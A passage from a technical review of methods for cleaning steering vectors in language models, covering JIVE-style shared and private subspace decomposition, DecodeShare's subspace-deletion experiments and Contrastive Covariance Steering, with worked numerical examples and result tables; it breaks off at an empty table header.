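
Drexler, Risk and colleagues (2025), whose *DeepJIVE* extends the method to neural networks, note that shared information leaks into the private parts if the shared rank is too low, and private information leaks into the shared part if it is too high. For a steering vector, too low a rank would leave some of the task-general component in place, while too high a rank could remove some of the intended behavior.

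One way to choose the rank is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the samples separately in each block, which breaks the link between blocks but keeps the structure inside each block. Any patterns that still seem shared must be coincidences, so the researcher counts only patterns in the original data that are stronger than nearly all of them. With 1,000 permutations on data from 234 brain tumors, Lock and colleagues found 5 shared patterns, 33 private to gene expression and 13 private to microRNA (short RNA molecules that help regulate genes). *Interpretive JIVE* (Murden, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses a permutation test, with the angle-based method.

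Feng and colleagues use two angle thresholds instead, and a direction must pass both. For the first, they generate random subspaces of the same dimensions and record the smallest angle between them each time. The threshold is the angle that only 5% of these random pairs fall below. For the second, they estimate how far noise could have rotated each block's subspace. By a theorem of Wedin, if they kept the correct number of patterns in block k, this rotation θ_k satisfies

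sin θ_k ≤ max(‖E_kV_k‖, ‖E_kᵀU_k‖) / σ_min,

where U_k now holds the block's main directions in feature space and σ_min is the strength of the weakest pattern they kept. In other words, the subspace is reliable if the noise is weak compared with the weakest signal in it. Noise can rotate both blocks, so a truly shared direction can appear in them at an angle of up to θ₁ + θ₂.

Both thresholds depend on how many patterns the researcher keeps in the first step. When Feng and colleagues kept only two patterns from Y, they missed the shared direction, because about 80% of it was in Y's third-strongest pattern. When they kept three patterns from each block, one too many for X, the noise threshold became so loose that they could no longer rule out the private patterns 45° apart as shared. In the Spanish data, the second shared pattern, which seems to reflect the spread of cars and later improvements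 in road safety, also appeared only when they kept a third pattern for men. A shared direction can therefore be a minor source of variation in one of the blocks.

The threshold also determines whether partly overlapping directions count as shared. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, by Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with a small artificial example in which one dataset contains noisy copies of features in another. One feature has a correlation of 0.7 with its copy, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Angle-based JIVE left this feature entirely in the private part. Methods that erase everything with any correlation removed it, but they also removed two useful features whose correlation with their copies was only 0.3. The researchers' own method removes directions above a correlation that the user chooses, and any cutoff between 0.3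 and 0.7 gave the result they wanted. However, they designed the example to show this advantage and knew in advance which features to keep, which someone cleaning a steering vector doesn't know.

### Three related methods

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. Contrastive PCA finds directions along which a target dataset varies more than a background dataset. It chooses directions w that maximize wᵀ(C₁ − γC₂)w, where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the target and background data and γ sets how heavily background variation counts against a direction. The two datasets don't need the same samples, which makes the method convenient for steering. The covariance filter of Xenos and colleagues belongs to this family. But because contrastive PCA compares amounts of variation, it can keep a direction along which both datasets vary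 if the target varies more.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) needs the same samples in both blocks. It finds pairs of feature combinations, one from each block, that are as strongly correlated as possible. These correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the blocks' row spaces, so CCA is closely related to angle-based JIVE. CCA fails on raw data with more features than samples, because some combination of features can match almost any pattern exactly and even random blocks will seem perfectly correlated. Angle-based JIVE avoids this by first reducing each block's dimension. Murden and colleagues show that angle-based JIVE is equivalent to running CCA on the blocks' leading principal components.

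Partial least squares (PLS) instead maximizes covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so patterns that vary more have an advantage. Two patterns with a correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of 1 have a covariance of 0.9, while two with a correlation of 0.3 and standard deviations of 10 have a covariance of 30. PLS would choose the second pair first, although its patterns are less correlated.

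Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, prove that PLS has serious limits when the numbers of samples and features are both large and grow in proportion. Strong private variation can produce leading directions unrelated to the shared signal. If a shared pattern is only partly aligned between the blocks, PLS can find it twice, which makes the shared subspace seem larger than it is. Even when the alignment is perfect, the estimated directions are generally skewed, and adding samples and features in the same proportion doesn't correct this. PLS is still better than separate PCA at detecting shared directions. Whenever PCA on each block detects them all, PLS does too, and they stand out more clearly. But detecting a shared direction isn't enough to remove it cleanly from a steering vector, because projecting out a skewed estimate leaves some of the shared component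 behind and removes something else.

### Blocks that share features instead of samples

JIVE assumes that each column refers to the same sample, such as a patient, year or tumor, in every block. Some language data fit this layout. In *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings*, Wang and Li (2020) applied JIVE to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems used to represent words, with words as the samples and each set of embeddings as a block with its own features. For two 200-dimensional sets, one trained on Twitter and one mainly on Wikipedia, they found 123 shared dimensions that explained 83% and 76% of the variation, respectively. They also found that replacing a weaker set of embeddings with its shared part could greatly improve the classification of text as positive or negative.

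Activations from different tasks have the opposite layout, with matching features but unmatched samples. Suppose one block comes from 500 arithmetic problems and another from 800 sentences to translate. Both blocks record the same 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, but the 17th arithmetic problem has nothing to do with the 17th sentence. Using the same prompts for every task would match the samples but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because cleaning a steering vector requires shared directions in activation space. JIVE would instead find shared patterns across prompts, and the same pattern could lie along different activation directions in each block.

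Transposing the tables solves this problem by making the shared patterns run across features. *Batch-effect correction in single-cell RNA sequencing data using JIVE* does this with batches that contain different cells but measure the same genes. For language models, *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) also works in activation space, measuring the principal angles between the main subspaces of activations with and without steering. When steering was applied near the output, the subspaces overlapped less and the model did worse on its tasks.

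For many blocks, a convenient tool is the average projector. If the columns of V_k are now perpendicular unit vectors that span block k's subspace of activation space, then P_k = V_kV_kᵀ projects onto that subspace, and the average is

P̄ = (1/K) Σ_k P_k.

For any unit vector x, xᵀP̄x is the average squared cosine of the angle between x and each of the K subspaces. It equals 1 only if x lies in all of them, so the directions common to every block are exactly the eigenvectors of P̄ with eigenvalue 1. With two blocks, each pair of principal directions separated by an angle φ gives the eigenvalues (1 + cos φ)/2 and (1 − cos φ)/2. The eigenvalues of P̄ are the σ² values from angle-based JIVE divided by K, so the two calculations are equivalent.

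Zhang, Sang and Qin (2025) use this approach in *Learning Shared and Source-specific Subspaces across Multiple Data Sources for Functional Data*, for example on air pollution measurements from five cities. They also show why averaging the covariance matrices can fail, using an example in which two sources each have three main directions, two of them shared. The strongest direction in each source is private and has a variance of 1, while the shared directions have variances of 1/4 and 1/9. In the average covariance, the private directions have variances of about 0.5 and the shared ones 0.18, so the private directions rank above the shared ones. The average projector does not depend on the variances, and it gives the shared directions an eigenvalue of 1 and the private ones 0.5.

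Another option is *Personalized PCA* (Shi and Al Kontar, 2022), which fits perpendicular shared and private directions together. Shi and Al Kontar prove that under mild conditions it can recover both, even when the sources have very different covariance matrices.

Estimated subspaces are never exact, so a researcher has to accept eigenvalues a little below 1, and these are ambiguous. With ten blocks, an eigenvalue of 0.9 could belong to a direction that lies in nine of them and is perpendicular to the tenth, or to one about 18° from all ten. Comparing against random subspaces is a weak test, because any direction along which most text varies would easily have a higher eigenvalue than random subspaces produce, whether or not the tasks depend on it. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest directions in two random 50-dimensional subspaces are typically about 77° apart, which corresponds to an eigenvalue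 of 0.61.

JIVE also usually starts by subtracting each feature's mean, while a steering vector v is a difference between means. If a block contains equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this difference remains after centering and adds ¼vvᵀ to the block's covariance. The first SVD may still discard v if it is short compared with the ordinary variation between texts. The vector could then have little overlap with its own block's subspace, so researchers should check the overlap before treating that subspace as a description of the behavior.

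No published study appears to have applied JIVE itself to steering vectors. DecodeShare does look for shared directions, but by running PCA on pooled activations from many tasks. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition as JIVE to train small sets of added weights for several tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose activation space has three dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃. Block A spans e₁ and e₂. Block B spans e₁ and a second direction, which lies in the plane of e₂ and e₃ at 60° to e₂. Both blocks contain e₁, so its eigenvalue is 1. The other two eigenvalues are (1 + cos 60°)/2 = 0.75 and (1 − cos 60°)/2 = 0.25. The eigenvector for 0.75 lies halfway between e₂ and block B's second direction, 30° from each.

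Suppose the steering vector is v = (3, 2, 0), the score for the intended behavior has slopes (0.5, 1, 0) along the three axes, and a capability score has slopes (−0.4, −0.1, 0). To first order, steering at strength 1 changes the behavior score by 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 and the capability score by 3 × (−0.4) + 2 × (−0.1) = −1.4.

Projecting out e₁ leaves (0, 2, 0), which has to be rescaled to the original length of √13, or about 3.61. A looser threshold would also remove the 0.75 direction, (0, 0.87, 0.5), leaving (0, 0.5, −0.87), which has to be rescaled to the same length.

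| Vector | Coordinates | Effect on behavior | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2, 0) | 3.50 | −1.40 |
| Without e₁, length restored | (0, 3.61, 0) | 3.61 | −0.36 |
| Also without the 0.75 direction, length restored | (0, 1.80, −3.12) | 1.80 | −0.18 |

Removing the truly shared direction cuts the capability loss by about three quarters and slightly strengthens the behavior. Removing the partly shared direction as well halves both effects, so the capability loss per unit of behavior doesn't improve. Most of the vector now lies along e₃, which affects neither score to first order. Bringing the behavior back to 3.5 would require a vector about 7 units long, twice as long as without the second removal. At that length, second-order effects could easily make the second removal do more harm than good.

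### Shared variance and causal importance

Removing the shared direction helped in the example because of the slopes, which no decomposition of the activations can reveal. With the same blocks and the same v, but behavior slopes of (1, 0.5, 0) and capability slopes of (−0.1, −0.4, 0), the original vector changes the behavior by 4.0 and the capability by −1.1. Projecting out e₁ and restoring the length reduces the behavioral effect to 1.80 and increases the capability loss to 1.44. Removing the shared direction therefore makes the vector worse here, even though the average projector is the same as before.

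How much tasks vary along a direction does not establish whether steering along it will affect them. Many tasks may vary along a shared direction simply because their prompts differ in length, even if the model does not use that direction to solve them. Steering along a private direction may still damage tasks outside the chosen blocks, or tasks within them that vary little along it.

The amount of variance a part explains is also a poor guide to how useful it is. In the brain tumor data of Lock and colleagues, the shared part explained only 14% of the variation in gene expression and the private part 58%, yet nearly all the differences between the four tumor subtypes were in the shared part. A researcher who discarded the shared part as background would have lost the most useful signal. Similarly, in Wang and Li's sentiment results, the shared part of the embeddings could do better than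 the original embeddings.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that removing a leading direction from steering vectors can weaken the intended behavior. It applied PCA to the differences between positive and negative activations to find their main direction of variation. Projecting this direction out of vectors averaged over prompts and answers lowered the steering success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. This shows that a dominant direction can be the useful part of a vector. It doesn't show that shared directions carry the behavior, because the direction came from examples of the target behavior and not from a comparison of many tasks.

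One could bring the outcome into the decomposition itself. In *sJIVE*, Palzer, Wendt and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary JIVE splits the variation without regard to the outcome a researcher wants to predict. Their supervised version minimizes a weighted sum of two errors,

η‖X − shared − private‖² + (1 − η)‖y − prediction from both parts‖²,

where y is the outcome, and η = 1 gives ordinary JIVE. In simulations it predicted better than existing methods when the data were very noisy. For steering, y could be a behavior or capability score, although the blocks would again need a different layout. The resulting directions would predict the score, but a direction can predict a score without affecting it.

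## Removing directions that many tasks share: DecodeShare

Shao, Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the mixture hypothesis in *DecodeShare*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They searched for directions along which a model's activations vary in many unrelated tasks. Deleting those directions while the model answered questions badly damaged its answers, but projecting them out of steering vectors had only small and uneven benefits for steering.

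### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and caches a key and a value for each token at every layer. The value holds the information that attention heads read from that token. During decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token passes through the layers alone, and attention heads use the cache to read information from the prompt.

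Steering can act while the model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer (decoding). *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that a change to a prompt token influences the answer because later tokens attend to it, while steering during decoding also changes the new tokens' activations directly. Shao and colleagues collect activations only during decoding because they intervene then. They suspected that directions found in prompts might not match the ones a model uses during decoding.

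Apart from rounding, a transformer computes the same activation for a token whether it processes the token alone using the cache or along with the rest of the text. The prefill and decoding activations differ because the researchers sample different tokens. They take prefill activations from the last token of each prompt, which may be the same symbol every time if the prompts follow a template, and decoding activations from the varied words of the answers.

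### How DecodeShare finds shared directions

The algorithm works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on prompts from several tasks and record the activation of each generated token.
2. Subtract each task's mean activation, which leaves only the variation within tasks.
3. Take the same number of activations from every task and pool them.
4. Run PCA on the pool and keep enough directions to explain 95% of the variance.
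5. For each task, compute the fraction of its variance that lies along each of these directions.
6. Call a direction shared if this fraction is at least 0.001 in every task (or, in a looser version, in most tasks).

On Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 10, PCA kept 2,989 of the 4,096 possible directions. If a task varied equally along all 2,989, each would account for about 0.00033 of the task's variance. A direction therefore counts as shared only if it accounts for at least about three times that average in every task. With eight tasks, 109 directions met this threshold. The number was 73 in Qwen2.5 7B, 112 in Llama 3.1 8B and 124 in Falcon 7B, or 2–3% of each model's dimensions.

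These counts depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama 2, a threshold of 0.0001 would admit 2,353 directions, and a threshold of 0.01 only one. Shao and colleagues compared their counts with those from two kinds of scrambled data, which rarely produced as many shared directions at the default threshold. When they lowered the threshold to 0.0003 on a set of thirteen tasks, the counts for Llama 3.1 and Falcon no longer clearly exceeded those from one kind of scrambled data. The counts also depend on the choice of tasks. At the default threshold, no direction in Llama 2 passed in all thirteen tasks, though 35 passed in at least eight.

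Unlike angle-based JIVE, DecodeShare selects directions by how much the tasks' activations vary along them, so it can miss a low-variance direction that every task uses. PCA on pooled data can also blend a shared direction with a private one, and the later steps can't separate them.

### Deleting the shared subspace

Let the columns of Q be the shared directions. At each generated token, the researchers replace the activation h with h − λQQᵀh, where λ is the fraction of the shared part they delete. They do not change the prompt's activations.

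The shared directions have high variance, so deleting them removes more of the activation than deleting the same number of random directions. Shao and colleagues therefore matched two controls by energy, the average squared length of the part of the activation that the intervention removes. Both controls use directions that failed the sharing test. One keeps the number of directions fixed and subtracts a larger multiple of the activation's component along them, which can reverse the component's sign. The other deletes more directions until the energy matches, and it needed 1,843 to match a full deletion of the shared subspace.

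The table gives average accuracy for Llama 2 7B Chat on five multiple-choice tasks: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, AQuA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. The researchers used forced-choice scoring, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so accuracy didn't depend on the model formatting its answers correctly. The unmodified model scored 44.7%, and random guessing would score 28%.

| Fraction λ of shared part deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Control: same number of directions | Control: more directions |
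|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 43.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 43.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 40.4 | 43.3 |

Deleting the whole shared part reduced the model almost to guessing, while removing the same energy elsewhere did much less harm. This is strong evidence that the damage depends on which directions are deleted. But deleting half of the shared part lowered the score by only 1.4 points, about as much as the controls did. At λ = 1.5, where the intervention reverses part of the activation, the control with a fixed number of directions also reduced the model to chance. Evidently, a large enough disturbance outside the shared subspace can do the same damage.

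Deleting a subspace might harm a task only because that task helped define the subspace. Shao and colleagues therefore re-estimated the subspace with each task left out in turn, then tested the deletion on that task. Each entry in the next table gives the accuracy of the unmodified model, with the shared subspace deleted, and with a random control deleted, in that order.

| Task | Written answers | Forced choice |
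|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 17.7 / 15.4 / 19.7 | 24.0 / 17.3 / 22.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | – | 50.9 / 40.4 / 50.6 |
| BoolQ | 32.2 / 21.1 / 32.2 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.3 / 10.9 / 21.5 | 54.1 / 50.0 / 54.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 / 0.1 / 13.3 | 4.9 / 2.3 / 4.7 |
| LogiQA | – | 32.7 / 26.9 / 33.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 26.2 / 13.2 / 25.4 | 50.2 / 41.6 / 52.4 |
| PIQA | 37.4 / 31.4 / 36.7 | – |
| QASC | 20.2 / 8.9 / 20.4 | 48.5 / 40.7 / 49.0 |
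| StrategyQA | 48.2 / 20.2 / 47.3 | 55.5 / 52.3 / 56.3 |
| Average | 27.4 / 15.1 / 27.1 | 40.1 / 33.9 / 40.3 |

Deleting the subspace clearly hurts performance even on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The loss is about twice as large for written answers as for forced choices, partly because deletion disrupts the form of the answers. The scoring program could extract a final answer from 70.5% of the unmodified model's responses but only 51.5% after deletion, and the share of responses that ended properly fell from 90.8% to 45.3%. Even the unmodified model scored only 32.2% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, so the written scores measure formatting as well as knowledge.

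When the researchers scored the full text of each option instead of its letter, deleting the same subspace still lowered performance by 7.8 points, compared with 11.7 for letters. The subspace also carried information about digits, equation symbols and phrases that mark steps of reasoning, but its directions were no more closely aligned with sentiment words than other directions were. On GSM8K, deleting it during only the first, middle or last third of an answer reduced accuracy from 25.0% to 14.1%, 6.2% and 12.5% respectively, so the model relies on it throughout.

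Deleting the shared subspace did damage in other models, too. At layer 10, it turned 449 correct multiple-choice answers into wrong ones in Llama 2 7B, 97 in Falcon and 548 in Qwen. The most surprising result was at layer 48 of Llama 2 70B, where the algorithm found only two shared directions, yet deleting them lowered scores on four tasks by an average of 20.3 points.

### Deletion also removes the average

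Two directions seem too few to carry everything a model needs to answer such different questions. A simpler explanation is that DecodeShare finds the directions in centered activations but deletes them from the original ones, so it removes the average activation along them as well as the variation around it.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns about this problem. Suppose every activation has a value near 10 along some direction, and the later layers have come to rely on that constant. Setting it to 0 could ruin the model's answers even though the value says nothing about the input. The remedy is to replace the component with its mean,

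h′ = h + QQᵀ(μ − h),

where μ is the average activation over a dataset. If accuracy survives this replacement, the model needed the constant and not the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about deleting parts of a network: zero is an arbitrary value, so a sound result should also hold when researchers substitute the mean.

DecodeShare's energy-matched controls don't rule out this explanation, because a model may depend on one constant far more than on another of the same size. In another experiment that bears on it, Shao and colleagues restored a shared component on questions that the model answered correctly before deletion and incorrectly afterward. On AQuA, at layer 10 of Llama 2, restoring the question's own component recovered 75.1% of 169 answers, and using the component from a different question recovered 78.7%. Components from other tasks worked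 about as well.

These components can't have restored information about the particular question. Shao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the subspace is a general channel for making decisions and doesn't store the answers themselves. But the result would also make sense if the later layers only needed a typical value in that subspace. Deeper in the network, at layer 24, a component from a different question recovered only 36.4% of answers in Llama 2 and 24.6% in Qwen, while the question's own component recovered 57.6% and 100%. The variation at that layer does seem to carry more specific information.

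Some of the other restoration results are less impressive than they look. Restoring the whole shared component at every step undoes the deletion, so it recovered 100% of multiple-choice answers. Restoring components outside the subspace recovered none, because the deletion hadn't removed anything there. At layer 10 of Qwen, patching in a random subspace recovered 49.8% of the lost answers, so part of the damage in that model isn't specific to the shared directions.

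### Directions from prompts and directions from answers

Shao and colleagues also claim that a shared subspace estimated from prompts is a poor substitute for one estimated during generation. They deleted each subspace during generation, using the same number of directions for both. The table gives average accuracies from several of their comparisons.

| Test | Unmodified | Subspace from answers | Subspace from prompts | Random |
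|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, written answers, 8 tasks, 129 directions | 39.2 | 21.2 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| 7B, 7 tasks, 48 directions | 50.8 | 31.3 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| 7B, forced choice, 8 tasks, 126 directions | 48.8 | 29.8 | 30.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 tasks | 69.2 | 46.3 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, 4 tasks | 61.7 | 29.7 | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, 4 tasks | 77.0 | 42.2 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Most rows support the claim, but the third contradicts it because the subspace from prompts did almost exactly as much damage as the one from answers. A smaller version of the test, with 16 directions, gave 36.2% and 36.8%. In both versions, the difference reappeared on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. Deleting 126 directions taken from answers reduced its accuracy from 19.6% to 0.3%, while deleting 126 taken from prompts left it at 19.1%. The two subspaces may have done similar damage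 in the third row because the model makes a forced choice immediately after the prompt, when its activation may still resemble that of the last prompt token. That wouldn't explain why the other multiple-choice tests came out differently, so details of the scoring probably matter too.

The amount of data may also contribute. Each prompt has only one last token but yields many generated ones, so the subspace from prompts was probably estimated from far fewer activations. At layer 10 of Llama 2, the average angle between the two subspaces was 79.7°, close to the roughly 85° expected for random subspaces of that size. However, sampling tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one also rotated the generation subspace, by an average of 57° to 71° depending on the layer and the amount of randomness. The estimated directions evidently depend on how tokens are chosen, not just on whether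 the model is reading a prompt or generating text.

Prompts can be a very good source of steering vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compared vectors from different sources, adding all of them only during generation. Averaged over three models, vectors from the last token of a prompt that requested the behavior succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that displayed the behavior. At the last prompt token, the model is about to begin its answer. This suggests that good vectors come from tokens where the model is about to produce the behavior, whether those tokens are in the prompt or the answer.

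The same study cleaned its vectors without looking for a shared subspace. It used a conversation that led the model toward a behavior, such as mentioning dogs, and recorded the activation just before the behavior appeared. It then removed the earlier instructions and examples, kept the same final question and unfinished answer, and subtracted the new activation from the first. This cancels features the two prompts share. The method raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma, 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama and 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen, compared with the usual subtraction of negative examples. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what settings chosen in advance would achieve. Still, the gains are much larger than any DecodeShare obtained by projection.

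### Projecting the shared part out of steering vectors

Shao and colleagues measured overlap as ‖Qᵀv‖/‖v‖, the length of the steering vector's shared part divided by its full length. The overlap was 0.405 for BoolQ, 0.386 for RTE (whether one text follows from another) and 0.391 for SST-2 (whether a movie review is positive), so the shared part accounted for about 15–16% of each vector's squared length.

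That is far more than a random direction would have, but a random direction is again a weak baseline. If about a hundred directions each hold at least 0.1% of a task's variance, together they hold at least 10%. Even the difference between two arbitrary activations from the same task would therefore have, on average, about 10% or more of its squared length in the subspace. The overlaps don't show that steering vectors are especially likely to point along shared directions.

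The researchers then projected out half or all of the shared part. They scored each vector by how much it increased the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

| Task | Original vector | Half projected out | Fully projected out | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.0383 | 0.0357 | 0.0312 | −0.0100 |
| RTE | 0.0173 | 0.0171 | 0.0162 | −0.0005 |
| SST-2 | 0.0099 | 0.0130 | 0.0154 | 0.0012 |

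All of these effects are tiny. The largest, 0.0383, raises the odds of the correct answer by about 4%. Projection weakened the effect on BoolQ by 19% and on RTE by 6%, and strengthened it on SST-2 by 56%. It also shortened the vectors by about 8%, which would weaken a linear effect by about the same amount, so shortening alone could explain the loss on RTE.

The table doesn't list the shared part's effect separately, but it can be estimated by subtraction because the effects changed almost linearly as the researchers removed more of the shared part. The shared part moved the model toward the right answer by about 0.007 on BoolQ and 0.001 on RTE, and toward the wrong answer by about 0.0055 on SST-2. Since it helped the intended effect on two of the three tasks, it is not simply contamination.

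Shao and colleagues hoped that projection would also make steering less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but the evidence that it does is weak. They used three templates per task and measured how much the effect of steering varied among them. With projection, the variation fell slightly on RTE but rose on BoolQ and SST-2. They also measured how often steering moved the model toward the wrong answer under the worst template. This rate stayed at 36.3% on BoolQ, fell from 48.4% to 46.5% on RTE and rose from 43.4% to 46.5% on SST-2.

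A final experiment steered Llama 2 toward talking like a pirate. The researchers used the main directions of variation in ordinary generated text, without requiring them to be shared across tasks. They counted a response as a success if it contained at least two pirate expressions. With random sampling, the original vector succeeded 3.3% of the time. Removing its part along the top 16 directions raised this to 10.0%, and removing 64 raised it to 12.7%, but removing 128 reduced it to 6.3%. When the model always chose the most likely word, the success rate rose from 4% to 12% with 16 directions removed and fell to zero with 128. Removing a moderate number of directions seems to help, but the original vector rarely worked, which left plenty of room for improvement. Unless the researchers restored the vectors' lengths, part of the gain may have come from weaker steering.

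In the conference abstract, Shao and colleagues call projection a "simple offline adjustment" with trade-offs that depend on the task. In the full paper they still call it a repair, but they say their main aim is to diagnose interference, not to design a stronger steering method. The results justify this caution, because projection helped some vectors and weakened others, and removing too many directions also removed the intended behavior.

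More importantly, none of these tests measured side effects. They didn't check whether projection makes the BoolQ vector less harmful to arithmetic or the pirate vector less harmful to factual knowledge. The experiments show that steering vectors overlap the shared subspace and that the model needs something in that subspace, but not that the overlap causes the side effects of steering.

Anyone choosing among steering vectors should test them in the phase where they will be used. The researchers ranked 260 vectors by tests during either prompt processing or generation, and compared the rankings with how useful the vectors were during generation on new questions. For 32 CAA vectors, the rank correlation was −0.37 for tests during prompt processing and 0.70 for tests during generation.

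### Deleting a direction and adding along it

Deleting the shared directions and steering along them move the activation differently, so the damage from deletion doesn't imply that steering is also harmful. To first order, deleting the shared part of the activation h changes a capability score s by −∇s·QQᵀh, which depends on how much of h already lies along the shared directions. Steering with strength α changes s, through the shared part of v, by α∇s·QQᵀv, which depends on the direction of the steering vector v instead.

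Suppose the shared subspace has two dimensions. The activation's shared part is (10, 0), the steering vector's shared part is (0, 1), and the score has slopes (1, 0). Deleting the activation's shared part lowers the score by 10, but steering at strength 1 has no first-order effect on it, though both changes lie in the shared subspace. Deletion also moves the activation 10 units, while steering moves it only 1. In DecodeShare's results, deleting half of the shared part was almost harmless, so the collapse under full deletion is weak evidence about the effect of a small shift.

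Deletion can also make directions look less important than they are. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that a model often stores the same information in several places, so it can recover what researchers delete from one of them. Redundancy doesn't cancel the signal that steering adds, though a strong push may create activations the model would never produce by itself. Some of the 1,843 non-shared directions that Shao and colleagues deleted with little loss could therefore do great damage when a steering vector pushes along them. Performance fell to chance in their control that overshot zero because it disturbed such directions.

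According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), deletion suggests that a feature is necessary under the tested conditions, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used both methods on a single direction tied to an unwanted kind of response, which it calls derailing. Adding the direction produced the behavior. Projecting it out at all 80 layers reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Projecting out a random direction changed the wording of most responses but not the behavior.

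A corresponding test for DecodeShare would steer separately with the shared part QQᵀv and the remainder v − QQᵀv, scaled to equal length, and measure the intended behavior and accuracy on unrelated tasks. The SKOP experiment in *Don't Lose Focus* did roughly this for attention heads, but with a subspace chosen for its effect on attention.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that overlap alone is a poor predictor of effects on other behaviors. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, they estimated small subspaces for different kinds of refusal and sycophancy in six models, projected out one subspace at a time, and measured how the model's preference changed for the other behaviors. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, and some with low overlap had strong effects. Effects tended to be larger when the deleted subspace was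 also close to directions that tracked the model's final decision, such as whether to refuse. Sharma and colleagues stress that their projections delete subspaces rather than steer in a chosen direction, so this result doesn't establish which steering vectors will cause side effects either.

DecodeShare may also miss task-general directions because it subtracts each task's mean. Suppose arithmetic problems have values close to 5 along some direction and translation problems have values close to −5, with little variation within either task. The model might use this direction to track which task it is doing. After centering, however, both tasks have values near zero, and the algorithm discards the direction. It would also discard a direction with the same constant value in every task. A steering vector is itself a difference between means, so it could easily have a large component along such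 a direction and push an arithmetic problem toward translation. Projecting out DecodeShare's subspace would leave that component in the vector. It would be better to keep the task means as a separate set of directions and test the effect of steering along them than to skip the centering, since PCA might then find mainly the differences between tasks.

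## Filtering a direction against other concepts: Contrastive Covariance Steering

DecodeShare finds directions that many tasks share and subtracts them from a steering vector. Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), by Xenos and colleagues, instead finds a few directions along which the target concept stands out from other concepts. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them, so the unwanted directions don't have to be identified first.

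### How the filter works

The method needs examples of several concepts, not just the target. Xenos and colleagues run every example through the model and average its activations over tokens at one layer, which gives one vector h per example. They then build the steering vector in four steps:

1. Average the examples of each concept, then average those averages to get the grand mean μ_G. The target's displacement is δ = μ_t − μ_G, where μ_t is the target's own average.
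2. For each concept c, compute a scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples.
3. Compute A = S_t − r S̄, where S_t is the target's scatter and S̄ is the average scatter of the other concepts. Take the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W.
4. Project the displacement onto these directions: v = WWᵀδ.

As the model generates text, Contrastive Covariance Steering rescales v to length 1, multiplies it by α‖h‖ and adds the result to each token's activation h. With α = 0.6, the added vector is 60% as long as the activation.

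For any direction x of length 1, xᵀAx is the target's average squared distance from the grand mean along x, minus r times the same quantity for a typical other concept. This is contrastive PCA with several background datasets. *Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) used a similar objective to look for subspaces where words of one class have long vectors and all other words have vectors near zero.

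CCS measures scatter from the grand mean, so the scatter includes both the variation within each concept and the differences between concepts' averages. It can penalize a direction along which the other concepts' averages lie far apart, even if each concept varies little along it. DecodeShare would discard such a direction when it subtracts each task's mean.

The number r sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. Take the earlier map, where east is a topic, north is the intended behavior, and the target's displacement is 4 units east and 3 units north. Suppose the target's average squared distance from the grand mean is 18 along the east–west axis and 10 along the north–south axis. For the other concepts the figures are 20 and 1, with no correlation between the two axes. Then

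A = [18 − 20r, 12; 12, 10 − r],

with the rows separated by a semicolon. If the filter keeps one direction (k = 1), the cosine between the resulting vector and the topic is 0.81 for r = 0, 0.54 for r = 1, 0.23 for r = 3 and 0.07 for r = 10. A larger r turns the vector away from the topic and toward the behavior.

k sets how many directions the filter keeps. With k = 2, the filter would do nothing in this example, because two directions span the whole map. In the experiments, k ranged from 1 to 32, less than 1% of the residual stream's dimensions.

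CCS cannot distinguish the target concept from an accidental feature that occurs only in the target's examples. In the same example, if the other concepts had no scatter along the topic, r = 3 would turn the vector slightly *toward* the topic, to a cosine of 0.84. Similarly, if the target's examples were all unusually long and the other concepts' examples all had the same ordinary length, CCS would not remove the direction for length.

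### A confound with a known answer

The topic-skew experiment described earlier is the cleanest available test of the filter, because Xenos and colleagues introduced the contamination themselves. They found five topics by clustering the instructions' activations, then skewed one training set toward a single topic. The oracle in the table projects out the true topic direction, while CCS uses only the concept labels.

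| Vector | Cosine with the topic | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
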